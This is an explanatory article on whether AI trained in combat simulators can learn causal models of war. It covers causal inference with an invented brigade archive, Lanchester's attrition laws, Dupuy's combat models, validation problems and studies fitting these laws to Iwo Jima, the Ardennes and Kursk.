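# Can AI Learn Reliable Causal Models of War from Simulation?

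## What would it mean for an AI to have a causal model of war?

A causal model lets its user work out how an outcome would change if someone changed one of its causes. A causal model of war would let a commander or a government compare actions before taking any of them. If an armoured brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers built around tanks, attacked a defended town and failed, the model could be used to work out whether a second armoured brigade would have changed the result. Prussian officers worked through problems like this in games in the nineteenth century. *Wargaming and Combat Modeling for Analysis* (Appleget, 2019) recounts that by the early 1970s computers could run weeks of simulated ground combat with no human input. The newer idea is to train an AI on the games, the computer models and the records of past wars, and then ask it such questions.

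Armed forces are interested now because traditional wargames are slow, costly and hard to repeat, while an AI can play a simulated war thousands of times. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025), the US Air Force asked companies in November 2025 for simulations that run at up to 10,000 times real-time speed, with AI opponents that learn by trial and error.

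### Combat models, simulators and wargames

A combat model is a set of equations or rules that calculates attrition (the loss of people and equipment through fighting), movement or victory from the forces and conditions put into it. A very small one could be a printed table that lists how far the attacker advances in a day and what share of its troops each side loses, for each ratio of attackers to defenders and type of ground. A simulator is a computer program that runs a combat model forward in time, and an AI can act and train inside it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) similarly defines a simulation as "a method for implementing a model over time".

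In a wargame, players make the decisions of the opposing sides, and rules or umpires determine the results, a step called adjudication. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, describe how the US Naval War College traditionally does it. Players write orders, adjudicators carry them out as competent subordinate commanders, experts settle the outcome of each clash, and the game moves on to the next turn. Wargames often include combat models as well. The college's recent Global 21 game, which had over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play, also used simulators during adjudication to help work out whether forces had found and tracked certain ships.

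A closed-loop simulation has no human players, and a script makes every decision. Appleget, a retired US Army colonel who teaches wargaming at the Naval Postgraduate School, says a typical rule in such a script is to attack if you have more than three times the enemy's combat power. US Army analysts recognised that this was too crude for a full assessment, so two of the Army's analysis centres had people play out the alternative plans in a wargame before scripting the chosen plan into the simulator. Every closed-loop simulator thus contains both a model of weapons and a model of the people who decide how to use them, and one can be much better than the other.

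### Three levels of war

Analysts sort war by scale but do not agree on the labels. Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian who built combat models from the records of old battles, used six: war, campaign, battle, engagement, action and duel. The Dupuy Institute's *The Hierarchy of Combat* (2019) reproduces his definition of an engagement as a fight between forces no smaller than a company and no larger than a division, normally lasting a day or two. Davis and Zeigler's *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models* describes an engagement model as covering one or a few friendly vehicles or aircraft for seconds or minutes. Three broader levels are enough for asking what an AI could learn.

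The engagement level covers any single fight, whether it lasts seconds or days. An air-defence battery firing at an incoming aircraft is one example, and the brigade's attack on the town is near the upper end. Much of what matters at the lower end is physical, such as range, speed and the chance that a hit kills. Armies can measure a good part of this on test ranges.

A campaign is a series of operations aimed at one strategic objective, usually over several months. Germany's invasion of Western Europe in May 1940 is an example. At this level, sending the second brigade means taking it from somewhere else. Moving it uses roads and fuel that other units need, and the enemy has time to notice and move reserves.

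Political or strategic decisions are about whether to fight, threaten, escalate or settle. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players directed two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long and bitter border dispute. In a crisis like that, sending a second brigade to the border might persuade the other government to back down or to mobilise, and tank performance would have little effect on which it chose.

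A good model of one level of war does not give a good model of the next. Davis and Zeigler give the example of a commander whose planning model includes the average number of armoured vehicles an aircraft destroys per sortie. That number should be based on detailed study of weapons, flying distances, tactics and reconnaissance. They write that it too often has no documented basis, and that effectiveness in a campaign can't easily be estimated from test-range data. An AI's mastery of missile engagements is therefore very little evidence that it can model campaigns.

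### Prediction and intervention

A model fits the past when its outputs match the known results of past battles, and its builders can keep adjusting it until they match. Forecasting is harder because the model has to give the odds for a battle that hasn't happened yet. But a model can do both well and still be wrong about how adding a second brigade would change the outcome. A hypothetical archive of 200 attacks shows how this can happen.

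| Defence | One brigade: attacks | One brigade: wins | Two brigades: attacks | Two brigades: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90 | 72 | 10 | 9 |
| Strong | 10 | 2 | 90 | 36 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 100 | 45 |

A second brigade raised attackers' success rate from 80% to 90% against weak defences and from 20% to 40% against strong ones. Yet in the bottom row, which combines both, attackers with one brigade won 74% of the time and attackers with two won 45%. The second brigade looks harmful in these totals because commanders mostly sent it where they expected a hard fight.

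Statisticians write P(win | two brigades) for the probability of a win given that one *sees* two brigades. In the archive it is 45%, which is the right number for a forecaster. For example, a journalist who knows nothing about the defence and hears that a second brigade is on its way should lower their estimate of the odds of success.

The commander needs P(win | do(two brigades)), the probability of a win if somebody *makes* the number of brigades two, whatever it would otherwise have been. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, describe this "do" as an intervention that forces a variable to take a value, which produces new probabilities for everything downstream. Calculating it means keeping the part of the model that links brigades and defences to results and dropping the part that describes how commanders choose. Half the defences in the archive are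 weak and half strong, so two brigades would win 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% of the time, and one brigade would win 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. Sending the second brigade therefore raises the probability of winning by 15 percentage points, although two-brigade attacks in the archive succeeded 29 points less often than one-brigade attacks.

That calculation needed a record of how strong each defence was, and the assumption that nothing else affecting the result had guided the commanders' choices. Without the record, only the bottom row is left, which is equally compatible with second brigades clogging the roads and losing battles. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the available data are not enough to distinguish between candidate models. More battles of the same sort would not help. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, point out more generally that conclusions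 about interventions require assumptions beyond those that suffice for studying associations.

The question about the failed attack is harder still, because it is a counterfactual about one battle that has already happened. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's standard ladder of seeing, doing and imagining, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that each rung requires more than the one below. Suppose a perfect experiment had confirmed that against strong defences one brigade wins 20 attacks in 100 and two brigades win 40. The results would show only that a second brigade would have turned between 25% and 50% of the 80 defeats into victories. If it never spoils an attack that would have worked anyway, the answer is 20 of the 80, or 25%. If it spoils all 20 of those, through traffic jams or lost surprise, then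 all 40 of the two-brigade wins come from the 80 defeats, and the answer is 50%. Planners can mostly accept this uncertainty, because they need to know whether a second brigade *would* change the result of the next attack.

### The two gaps

The cleanest way to measure the effect of sending a second brigade would be to decide at random which attacks get one and compare how often each group succeeds, but no army does this. In a simulator, an experimenter can run the same attack a thousand times with one brigade and a thousand times with two, holding everything else the same. Because the experimenter sets the number of brigades, a commander's unrecorded judgement about the enemy can't distort the comparison. This is the main reason to think that simulation could teach an AI causes where historical records cannot. However, the experiment measures the effect of a second brigade in the simulator,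 which may differ from its effect in a real war.

There are therefore two gaps between a real war and an AI's model of it. The first is between the war and the simulator. The second is between the simulator and what the AI learns from it, and it can be wide if the AI has practised too little or has picked up an accidental pattern like the one in the archive's bottom row. Better AI and more varied training can narrow this second gap. Richens and Everitt proved that, for a certain class of decision problems, an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of "the data generating process", which is the simulator if the AI has trained only there.

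The three-to-one rule shows what this can lead to. Suppose an attacker has twice the defender's strength with one brigade and four times with two. In the simulator, the second brigade takes the ratio past three, so the scripted commander attacks. An AI that learns this has learned a genuine cause and effect, and it will pass every test in that simulator. But a real commander might attack at two to one because the government demands a victory, or hold back at four to one for lack of fuel. The AI has closed the second gap without narrowing the first.

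The first gap has been measured in one case. *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (Dupuy, 1990) reports the work of David Rowland, a British analyst who noticed that defensive rifle fire stopped almost every attack in field trials, whereas in history attacks often succeeded. Rowland studied more than 100 small-unit battles from the Boer War and the two World Wars and found that soldiers' performance under real fire fell by a further factor of seven to ten, on top of the allowance analysts already made for field conditions. An AI trained in a simulator built on the field trials would accurately learn what a second brigade achieves against defenders who shoot far better than frightened people do. Other parts of the gap have not been measured. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department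 of the Air Force, as saying in November 2026 that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate".

### What "reliable" could mean

Verification checks that a program does what its developers specified, while validation checks how well its output matches the real world. A simulator can pass verification and still fail validation badly, as Dupuy illustrates with a story from the early 1960s. Analysts at SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Europe, ran a model called ATLAS on the campaign of May 1940, which Germany won within weeks. In the simulation, the Allies reached the Rhine. After the analysts made some adjustments, the Allies reached Berlin. Nothing in the story suggests a programming error. Dupuy concluded that ATLAS could not represent the German strategy or how much better the Germans fought, while the analysts decided that 1940 was too long ago to matter. Dupuy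 had his own approach to modelling to promote and tells the story with some relish, but a model in which the losing side reaches the enemy's capital has clearly failed validation for that campaign.

The Department of Defense ties validation to a "specific intended use", so a model is reliable only for a particular purpose. The least demanding purpose is to rank options correctly. The Department of the Air Force's request, *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (2025), includes AI tools that "rank options", though as of April 2026 the service had no plan to follow it with a call for bids. A ranking can be correct despite large errors if they affect every option equally, but an error that mainly affects one option can change the order. For example, a simulation that exaggerates the effect of rifle fire would count against an infantry assault much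 more than against a bombardment.

A commander who must weaken another sector to get the second brigade also needs to know how much the brigade would help. Dupuy proposed rules of thumb for this kind of accuracy. A model should predict the right winner about 80% of the time, and its average loss and advance rates over five historical battles should each be within a factor of about 1.5 of the real averages.

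Calibrated probabilities are an even more demanding requirement. Of all the attacks to which the AI gives a 65% chance of success, about 65% should succeed. Checking this requires many comparable cases. Test ranges can supply them for missile shots, but there have been far fewer campaigns and hardly any crises between nuclear powers.

Dupuy's rules and ordinary calibration checks both compare a model with the outcomes of choices commanders actually made, so neither settles the causal question. An AI that gave every one-brigade attack in the invented archive a 74% chance of success and every two-brigade attack 45% would be perfectly calibrated on that archive, and it would advise the commander to attack with only one brigade. To catch that mistake, a tester needs cases in which the number of brigades changed for reasons unrelated to how hard the fight was expected to be, and commanders try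 hard to avoid deploying brigades that way.

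## How do combat models calculate the result of a battle?

In a simulator, whether a second brigade captures the town depends on the rule that calculates losses from the forces on each side. The best-known rules come from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer. According to Taylor's *Tactical Concentration and Surprise-in Theory* (1985), he published them in a series of articles in 1914, as a mathematical case for concentrating forces. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) describes his reasoning. Lanchester thought that ancient battles were mostly a series of duels, so a larger army did not kill more enemies for each soldier it lost. With modern weapons, several soldiers can fire at one enemy from different places, so the larger side gains much more from its numbers.

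### Lanchester's equations

Suppose that Blue has B soldiers, Red has R, and everyone can see a target and aim at it. Each Red soldier puts Blue soldiers out of action at a rate a, and each Blue soldier puts Red soldiers out of action at a rate b. The two armies then shrink at these rates:

dB/dt = −aR and dR/dt = −bB

The quantity bB² − aR² determines the winner. It stays constant throughout the battle because its rate of change, 2bB(−aR) − 2aR(−bB), is zero. If 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 800 Red soldiers of equal quality, then a = b, so B² − R² is also constant. It starts at 1,000,000 − 640,000 = 360,000, so when Red has no soldiers left, Blue has √360,000 = 600, having lost 400 to Red's 800.

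Blue does so well because its lead grows. If each soldier disables one enemy every ten hours on average, Red starts by losing 100 soldiers an hour and Blue 80. After an hour Blue has about 925 left and Red 704, so Red's fire has weakened more than Blue's. Red is gone after about 11 hours. This result follows the square law, under which an army's strength is the quality of its soldiers times the square of their number. The law also explains why Lanchester cared about concentrating forces. If Blue were split into two groups of 500 and Red's 800 soldiers fought one group at a time, Red would have 624 soldiers left after beating the first group and 374 after beating the second.

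The linear law describes soldiers who can't see individual targets and fire into the area the enemy occupies. A shell then hits more people if more people are there, so the losses on each side depend on both armies:

dB/dt = −aRB and dR/dt = −bBR

Dividing one equation by the other gives dB/dR = a/b, so bB − aR stays constant. In the same battle, Blue now loses one soldier for each one Red loses and finishes with 1,000 − 800 = 200. Lanchester's model of ancient combat as duels gives the same result.

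Later analysts added a logarithmic law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size. Dinges suggests that it could describe losses from disease or desertion. All three laws are special cases of a general form, dB/dt = −aR^p B^q and dR/dt = −bB^p R^q. Analysts can look for the values of p and q that best fit a real battle, as Dinges did for the 1943 Battle of Kursk.

| Law | p | q | What stays constant | 1,000 against 800, equal quality |
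|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | bB² − aR² | 600 left |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | bB − aR | 200 left |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | b ln B − a ln R | No winner; the ratio stays at 5 to 4 |

The choice of law can change the predicted effect of an intervention, such as sending reinforcements. Suppose a brigade of 3,000 attacks 3,000 entrenched defenders, each three times as effective as an attacker, and both sides fight to the last soldier (real units almost never do). The brigade loses under both the square law and the linear law, so its defeat can't show which law is right. Now suppose a second brigade of 3,000 joins the attack. Under the square law, the attackers' strength is 6,000² = 36 million and the defenders' is 3 × 3,000² = 27 million, so the attackers win with 3,000 soldiers left. Under the linear law, the strengths are 6,000 and 3 × 3,000 = 9,000, so the defenders win with 1,000 left.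 An AI trained in a simulator would learn the result given by whichever law the simulator's programmers had chosen.

*Implementation of the Quantified Judgment Model* (Desmond, 2007) gives the usual objections to Lanchester's equations. They assume that everyone on a side has the same weapon and that coordination is perfect, and they leave out terrain and fatigue. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver argue in *Combat Modeling Issues* that these objections confuse sufficient conditions for the equations with necessary ones. The gas law can be derived by treating a gas as a set of billiard balls, but it also works for gases that aren't much like billiard balls. In the same way, a simple equation might describe total losses in a large and messy battle. Davis and colleagues call this a reasonable hypothesis, but admit that nobody knows when it holds.

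A typical modern simulator divides the battlefield into areas and time into steps, rather than applying one equation to a whole war. In each area and step, it may use a Lanchester-type equation to calculate losses, with values of a and b that depend on the terrain, the defenders' preparations, exposed flanks and other factors. It then updates the forces, lets the commanders change their tactics and calculates the next step. This is much more flexible than Lanchester's original model, but somebody has to supply all those values. Many of the terrain factors are estimates from a time when computers were too slow to run enough detailed simulations to calculate them.

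### How many soldiers is a tank worth?

Lanchester's equations represent each side's strength as a single number, but a real brigade has rifles, tanks and howitzers. Modelers usually give each type of weapon a score, multiply it by the number of those weapons and add up the results. Desmond reports that in a study of the 1940 campaign in Flanders, Dupuy counted an Allied tank as 50 infantry soldiers and an Allied aircraft as 100. An Allied force of 1,000 infantry, 20 tanks and five aircraft would score 1,000 + 1,000 + 500 = 2,500.

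The weighted sum treats 20 tanks and 1,000 infantry as interchangeable, although the tanks are worth much more in open desert than in a forest. Dinges found no common method or rigorous criteria for choosing the weights, and earlier studies of Kursk had assumed them. Experts therefore choose the weights by judgement before any fighting is simulated.

Staff officers also compare such scores directly. In *Measuring Lethality*, Reynolds and Watling (2026), of the British defence think tank RUSI, reproduce a US Army planning table that recommends a ratio of 3 to 1 for attacking a prepared position, 2.5 to 1 for a hasty one and 1 to 1 for a counterattack on a flank. The table is a more careful version of the rule that scripted commanders follow in some simulators. Reynolds and Watling say very little operational data supports the 3-to-1 rule, partly because measuring combat power is so subjective.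 They still think it can help an experienced commander make a quick decision.

### Dupuy's models

Dupuy's Quantified Judgment Model (QJM) adjusts the weapon scores for the circumstances of the battle and the quality of the troops. It calculates each side's combat power as P = S × V × CEV, as Lawrence explains in *Combat Power vs Combat Power*. S is the strength of the force and its weapons, V covers the environment and the type of operation, and CEV (combat effectiveness value) covers human factors. The side with more combat power should win.

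Desmond's adaptation of the QJM for the US Marine Corps shows how to calculate S. For example, a weapon might fire 100 rounds an hour, work half the time, and hit half the time when it works. If each hit causes six casualties and the weapon's long range doubles its value, its lethality is 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 2 = 300. This score assumes unarmoured soldiers standing in formation, one to a square metre. Real soldiers spread out, so the analyst divides the score by a dispersion factor, which Dupuy set at 1 for ancient armies and 3,000 for the Second World War. In 1944 the weapon would therefore score 300 / 3,000 = 0.1. To get S, the analyst adds up the scores within each of six classes, such as infantry weapons and artillery, weights each total for the situation, and adds the weighted totals.

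Testers can measure a weapon's rate of fire and reliability, but choosing the weights and the form of the calculation takes judgement. For example, measurement can't show which of two ways to value range is better. Dupuy calculated the value from muzzle velocity so that he could compare weapons from different centuries, while Desmond used a weapon's range relative to that of an M-16 rifle.

V is a product of further multipliers. The multiplier for posture is 1.0 for attackers, 1.3 for defenders in a hasty position, 1.5 for those in a prepared position and 1.6 for those in a fortified one. Dupuy derived these values from how forces had performed in past battles. Other multipliers cover terrain, weather, season, mobility, air superiority and surprise. Some of them require a judgement about the particular battle. The Dupuy Institute notes, for example, that analysts had to decide whether surprise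 had been minor, substantial or complete. The effect of surprise then faded over three days.

Analysts calculate the CEV backwards from the result of a battle. *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness* (Hartley, Posen and colleagues, 1991) defines it as the quality of one side's troops divided by the quality of the other's. Suppose an attacker with a strength of 120 meets a defender with a strength of 100 in a prepared position, and nothing else matters. The position raises the defender's strength to 150, so the attacker has 120/150 = 0.8 times the defender's power and should fail, but it breaks through. Analysts then use the QJM to calculate, from the attacker's losses, advance and success, that it must have had 1.2 times the defender's power. The attacker's CEV is therefore 1.2/0.8 = 1.5.

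This is a sensible way to look for differences between armies, but the 1.5 also includes everything the model missed or got wrong. Fog that happened to help one side, or an inaccurate score for the defender's guns, would look like better soldiers. Averaging over many battles removes some of the luck, but it doesn't remove a mistake that recurs in every battle.

Hartley and colleagues calculated CEVs for 56 engagements and battles in the two World Wars. In the Second World War, the Germans had an average CEV of 1.54 against the British, 2.85 against the Soviets and 1.23 against the Americans. Their average against the Americans in the First World War was only 0.49. Hartley and colleagues suggest this was because the Germans of 1918 were dispirited and the Americans were fresh and eager. That is plausible, but it means that an army's CEV can change with the course of a war, when a forecaster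 most needs to know it.

A forecaster has to supply the CEV before the battle. Hartley and colleagues tried to predict it from 33 facts about each society, including its electricity production, infant mortality and number of pigs per person. Measures of industrialisation came closest, and they used these to estimate an American advantage of about 1.75 over the Soviet Union. They rightly presented this as a feasibility study. Their simplest analysis had only eight average CEVs, two of which compared Germany with itself, and some of the 33 facts were likely to match so few values by chance.

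Even researchers who know the wars well can choose different values. In *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models*, Lawrence (2010) reports that tests by The Dupuy Institute used a CEV of 2.5 for the Soviets in one case and 3.0 in others. That 20% difference is enough to raise a power ratio from 0.9, a predicted defeat, to 1.08, a predicted victory.

In 1990 Dupuy and James Taylor, the author of a treatise on Lanchester models, turned the QJM into the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model (TNDM). The QJM treated a long battle as a series of snapshots, while the TNDM uses differential equations to model time continuously. The TNDM also replaced some of the tables with formulas and introduced new scores for armoured vehicles. Lawrence says the new scores undervalued Second World War tanks by about 75% relative to other weapons of the time, so the institute uses the old scores for that war and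 the new ones for modern wars. It is unclear which scores would be right for a vehicle that has never been in a war.

### Single shots, individual vehicles and board games

Physics-based engagement models start with a single shot. If a missile has a 60% chance of hitting a tank, and a hit has a 50% chance of destroying it, the missile has a 30% chance of destroying the tank. Range tests can measure the first two probabilities, at least for the conditions on the range. Reynolds and Watling give the example of a helicopter with eight missiles, each with a hypothetical 75% chance of a kill. The helicopter could destroy six vehicles in a sortie, but whether it does also depends on the crew.

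A simulation of many individual units repeats this calculation for every shot in a battle. The computer tracks where each vehicle is, checks whether it can fire at an enemy and draws a random number to decide whether the shot succeeds. A developer of the US Army's training simulator WARSIM described such a system in a reply to The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). WARSIM records each vehicle's position, damage, fuel, ammunition and crew. It has separate hit and damage tables for each pairing of weapon and target, and the values in them vary with range, movement and how much of the target is exposed. It then adjusts the results for training, sleep, food and time in combat.

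The simulated troops also need to decide whether to fight, take cover or retreat. The WARSIM developer made up his own firepower scores for these decisions, partly from Dupuy's work, because he "never could find a paper" that explained the Army's scores. A simulator that calculates the damage to each vehicle can therefore still depend on someone's estimate of a tank's combat value.

Running a stochastic model many times gives a range of outcomes, while a deterministic model such as the TNDM gives only one for the same inputs. The range matters when a battle can go in two different ways. If an attack is equally likely to stall at once or break through for ten kilometres, the average advance is five kilometres, which is not one of the possible outcomes.

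Board-style games use a map divided into hexagons and a table of results. In a simple version, a player divides the total strength of the attacking units by that of the defenders, rolls a die and looks up the result, which might be that the defenders retreat one hexagon. The table is quick to use and everyone can see the rule. Its entries may come from history, from another model or from the designer's sense of what is reasonable. A computer can do the same thing. The American model IDAHEX combined hexagons with human players so that the players would concentrate on manoeuvre.

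Officers can learn false lessons from simplified combat models. *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) describes exercises in which each hexagon on the map had the average terrain of its region, so officers wrongly concluded that they couldn't cross certain regions. In other games, they learned that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers, because the models gave too little weight to surprise, speed and flank attacks.

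### From one level to the next

A campaign simulator usually can't follow every shot, so analysts feed it results from more detailed models. Test-range data give the chance that a missile destroys a tank. A simulation of a company-level battle uses that chance to calculate how many tanks each side loses in an hour. Those loss rates can become the coefficients a and b in a model of a division, and the division's losses and rate of advance can go into a model of the campaign.

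Errors compound from one step of the calculation to the next. If three steps each overstate losses by 20%, the final figure is 73% too high. Davis and Blumenthal report that detailed models often produced loss rates far above any in history. The Dupuy Institute objects that modellers multiply measured hit probabilities by numbers taken from other models or from judgement, so the result is also a judgement. That seems right, though one good measurement still narrows the range of plausible answers.

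Modellers who use test-range data usually add scaling factors until the results look roughly as expected. But a correct total doesn't show that the modelled causes are correct. Suppose a model predicts twice as many casualties as real battles produced. Halving all losses corrects the total whether real casualties were lower because soldiers aimed badly or because many of them couldn't see the enemy. But the predicted effect of adding a second brigade could depend on which explanation is right, for instance if its arrival would let more of the defenders see a target.

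Davis and Blumenthal would also use higher-level information to adjust the more detailed models, for example by making them agree with historical losses for whole divisions. Even then, someone must decide what to leave out at each level. Reynolds and Watling note that a wargame of a division can put more of the division's firepower into a small fight than the division could sustain. If the designer leaves out small fights, the game may omit the one that decides the battle.

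### The "base of sand"

Davis, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, and Blumenthal, a consultant to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, were both modellers. They argued that many of the Defense Department's combat models rested on a "base of sand" and that its whole approach to building and using them was "fatally flawed". The department put much effort into faster computers and lists of enemy units, but little into finding out how combat works. Models calculated attrition in great detail but relied on stereotypes in the data files to represent command, tactics and strategy, which history suggests matter at least as much. Some organisations accepted a new model if it produced the same answers as the old one in less time.

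In one of their examples, NATO was considering deep cuts to its forces in 1989 and asked how many divisions it needed at a minimum to cover the front. Analysts gave answers ranging from 15 to 45 and did not at first mention the uncertainty or their disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts were using models that dealt almost entirely with American defence.

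Modellers reasonably reply that they use models to compare options, not to forecast. Davis and Blumenthal partly agree, since they wanted people to treat models as tools for exploration instead of "answer machines". The WARSIM developer similarly defended his data as good enough for training but did not claim they were good enough for prediction. Davis and colleagues add that critics often exaggerate, since some models do represent manoeuvre and skilled analysts have used even old models well. But they also report a consensus that the department's campaign models were severely flawed.

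Comparisons can go wrong too, and Davis and Blumenthal give two examples. Light infantry divisions always did badly when analysts compared divisions by firepower score, but more detailed analysis that included the terrain could make them look very cost-effective for some missions. Officers also disagreed about whether the A-10, a ground-attack aircraft, should be the first or the last to be cut. Campaign simulations couldn't settle the disagreement because nearly all of them left out some of the ways aircraft affect a ground war, and different models left out different ones.

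Such models are better used for exploration, provided that the analyst varies the doubtful assumptions as well as the options. A commander who ran the attack on the entrenched defenders under both of Lanchester's laws would find that adding a second brigade wins the battle under the square law, but that both brigades are destroyed under the linear law. The commander would then need to find out whether the troops on each side will be able to see their targets.

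## Do combat models fit the battles of the past?

Most battle records are too sparse to show which of Lanchester's laws better matches the losses. Historians usually know at best how many soldiers each side had at the start and at the end. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, point out that such totals from a single battle support both laws equally, because an analyst can always find values of a and b that make either law give the right totals. Comparing many battles would help only if the battles differed just in the size of the forces, which Pincombe and colleagues call an "astounding" assumption. Analysts have therefore concentrated on the few battles with a record of each day's strengths and losses.

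### Iwo Jima and Inchon

In 1954 J. H. Engel applied the square law to the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima, in which US forces took the island from Japan in 36 days. He had daily strengths for the Americans but only starting and final strengths for the Japanese. He found values of a and b that gave a curve close to the real American numbers, judging the match by eye. According to Dinges, Engel also accepted that other Lanchester equations could fit the data.

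Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the exercise with a standard measure of fit:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The square law scored 0.994, the logarithmic law 0.941 and the linear law 0.903. Laws with many other exponents also scored above 0.99, so Stymfal concluded that laws unlike the square law also fit Iwo Jima very well.

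These scores make the fit look better than it is, because Stymfal compared troop strengths, not daily losses. Suppose a force of 1,000 soldiers loses 10 one day and 30 the next, alternating for ten days. A model that predicts 20 losses every day is off by 10 each time, and its R² for daily losses is zero. But its R² for the force's remaining strength is 0.985, because the errors cancel out and both the actual and predicted strengths fall from 1,000 to 800. Stymfal also calculated the coefficient a separately for each day, using the model's estimate of Japanese strength. The coefficient varied a great deal and tended to fall, although Lanchester's laws treat it as constant.

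Dean Hartley and Robert Helmbold studied the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War in the 1990s. They had counts of soldiers but not of weapons, and they modelled only American losses. Dinges reports that the square law did not fit when they kept its coefficients constant. It fit better when they treated the campaign as three separate battles of six or seven days each. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the square law was not a proven model of attrition but that they couldn't rule it out, and they asked for daily data from both sides.

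### The Ardennes

Such data exist for the Ardennes campaign, Germany's last big offensive in the west. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, used a new database of both sides' daily strengths and losses from 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945. He added up each side's forces, counting a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40. He used only ten of the 33 days because the intensity of the fighting varied so much. He tried many combinations of a, b, p and q, kept the one with the smallest squared errors, and concluded that the linear law fitted best. He also found an advantage for whichever side was attacking.

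Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, analysed the whole of the same campaign, included air sorties and estimated the exponents by regression. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted. His results were closest to the logarithmic law, in which an army's losses depend on its own size and not on the enemy's. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, tried to improve the square law's fit by adding variables for tactics and a shift in time, so analysts had by then fitted, or tried to fit, all three laws to one campaign.

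### Kursk

The Kursk database covers the southern part of the battle from 4 to 18 July 1943. The Dupuy Institute and the US Army's Center for Army Analysis built it from German and Russian archives, and it lists each unit's daily casualties, weapons, ammunition and position. There was hardly any fighting on the first day, which leaves 14 usable days.

Turker Turkes, then a student at the Naval Postgraduate School, tried 39 models on these data. The exponents that Bracken and Fricker found for the Ardennes did not fit Kursk. One of Turkes's best fits had p = 5.7 and q = 3.3, which would mean that doubling the enemy's strength multiplies an army's daily losses by more than 50. That is absurd, and the R² was still only 0.11.

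Earlier studies had counted every combat unit in the campaign, even those nowhere near the enemy, and Dinges suspected that this was part of the problem. On 5 July the Soviets had about 508,000 combat troops in the area, but only about 85,000 were in units that fought that day. When Dinges counted only the units that were fighting, the linear law reached an R² of 0.62, the logarithmic law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. An R² of 0.62 means that the linear law's total squared error was 38% of what it would be from predicting each side's average loss every day.

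On 12 July, the day of the great tank battle at Prokhorovka, the Soviet units in the fighting lost about 18,500 soldiers and vehicles. Dinges's coefficients underestimate these losses, giving about 14,200 under the linear law and about 8,900 under the square law. These figures count a tank or a howitzer as equal to one soldier, because those weights gave the linear law its best fit. The weights are unrealistic, but the choice had little effect on the fit. With Bracken's weights, the R² of the linear law fell only to 0.55.

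An R² of 0.62 is respectable for a battle as chaotic as Kursk, but Dinges used archival records of which units had fought each day, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When all combat units are counted, whose numbers a commander might know in advance, the linear law's R² was only 0.16 even with the most favourable weights.

Dinges considered the success of the linear law a significant finding. Lucas, who had supervised Dinges's thesis, reached a much less encouraging conclusion with Turkes in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004). They found that many different laws fitted about equally well, that none of the three basic laws fitted particularly well, and that no law with constant coefficients fitted very well. Pincombe and colleagues put their R² for Kursk at around 0.1 for all three laws. These results are compatible with Dinges's, because the differences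 between the laws are much clearer when the data include only the units in the fighting. Even then, there is reason to be cautious about the linear law's lead.

Lucas and Dinges (2004), in *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations*, returned to the fighting units. According to Pincombe and colleagues' summary, they divided the battle into four phases: German attacks on prepared defences, German attacks on hasty defences, German defence against the Soviet counterattack, and German withdrawal. The R² of all three Lanchester laws rose to about 0.8. A model that ignored the number of troops and predicted the average loss for each phase also reached about 0.8, so Lanchester's laws added almost nothing once the phase was known.

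### Why the battles don't identify a law

Turkes mapped the total squared error for each combination of p and q. The error was lowest across a wide, almost flat area, whereas data that clearly favoured one law would have produced a sharp minimum at that law's exponents. Several researchers had estimated the exponents from the same data, and their estimates were scattered across the map. A small change in method could shift the estimate a long way while barely affecting the fit. This failure of identifiability explains how competent analysts could find different laws in the same campaign.

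The choice of law matters for estimating the effect of reinforcements, although Lucas and Turkes conclude that "it does not matter which of these laws you use". Their conclusion is true for summarising the losses at Kursk. The table shows how each side's losses would have changed, under laws that Dinges fitted to the same 14 days, if twice as many Germans had fought on a given day.

| Law | R², weights chosen to fit | R², Bracken's weights | Soviet losses | German losses |
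|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (p = 1, q = 1) | 0.62 | 0.55 | Doubled | Doubled |
| Logarithmic (p = 0, q = 1) | 0.54 | 0.52 | Unchanged | Doubled |
| Square (p = 1, q = 0) | 0.29 | 0.22 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| Best exponents for Bracken's weights (p = 0.4, q = 1.4) | – | 0.58 | Up 32% | Up 164% |

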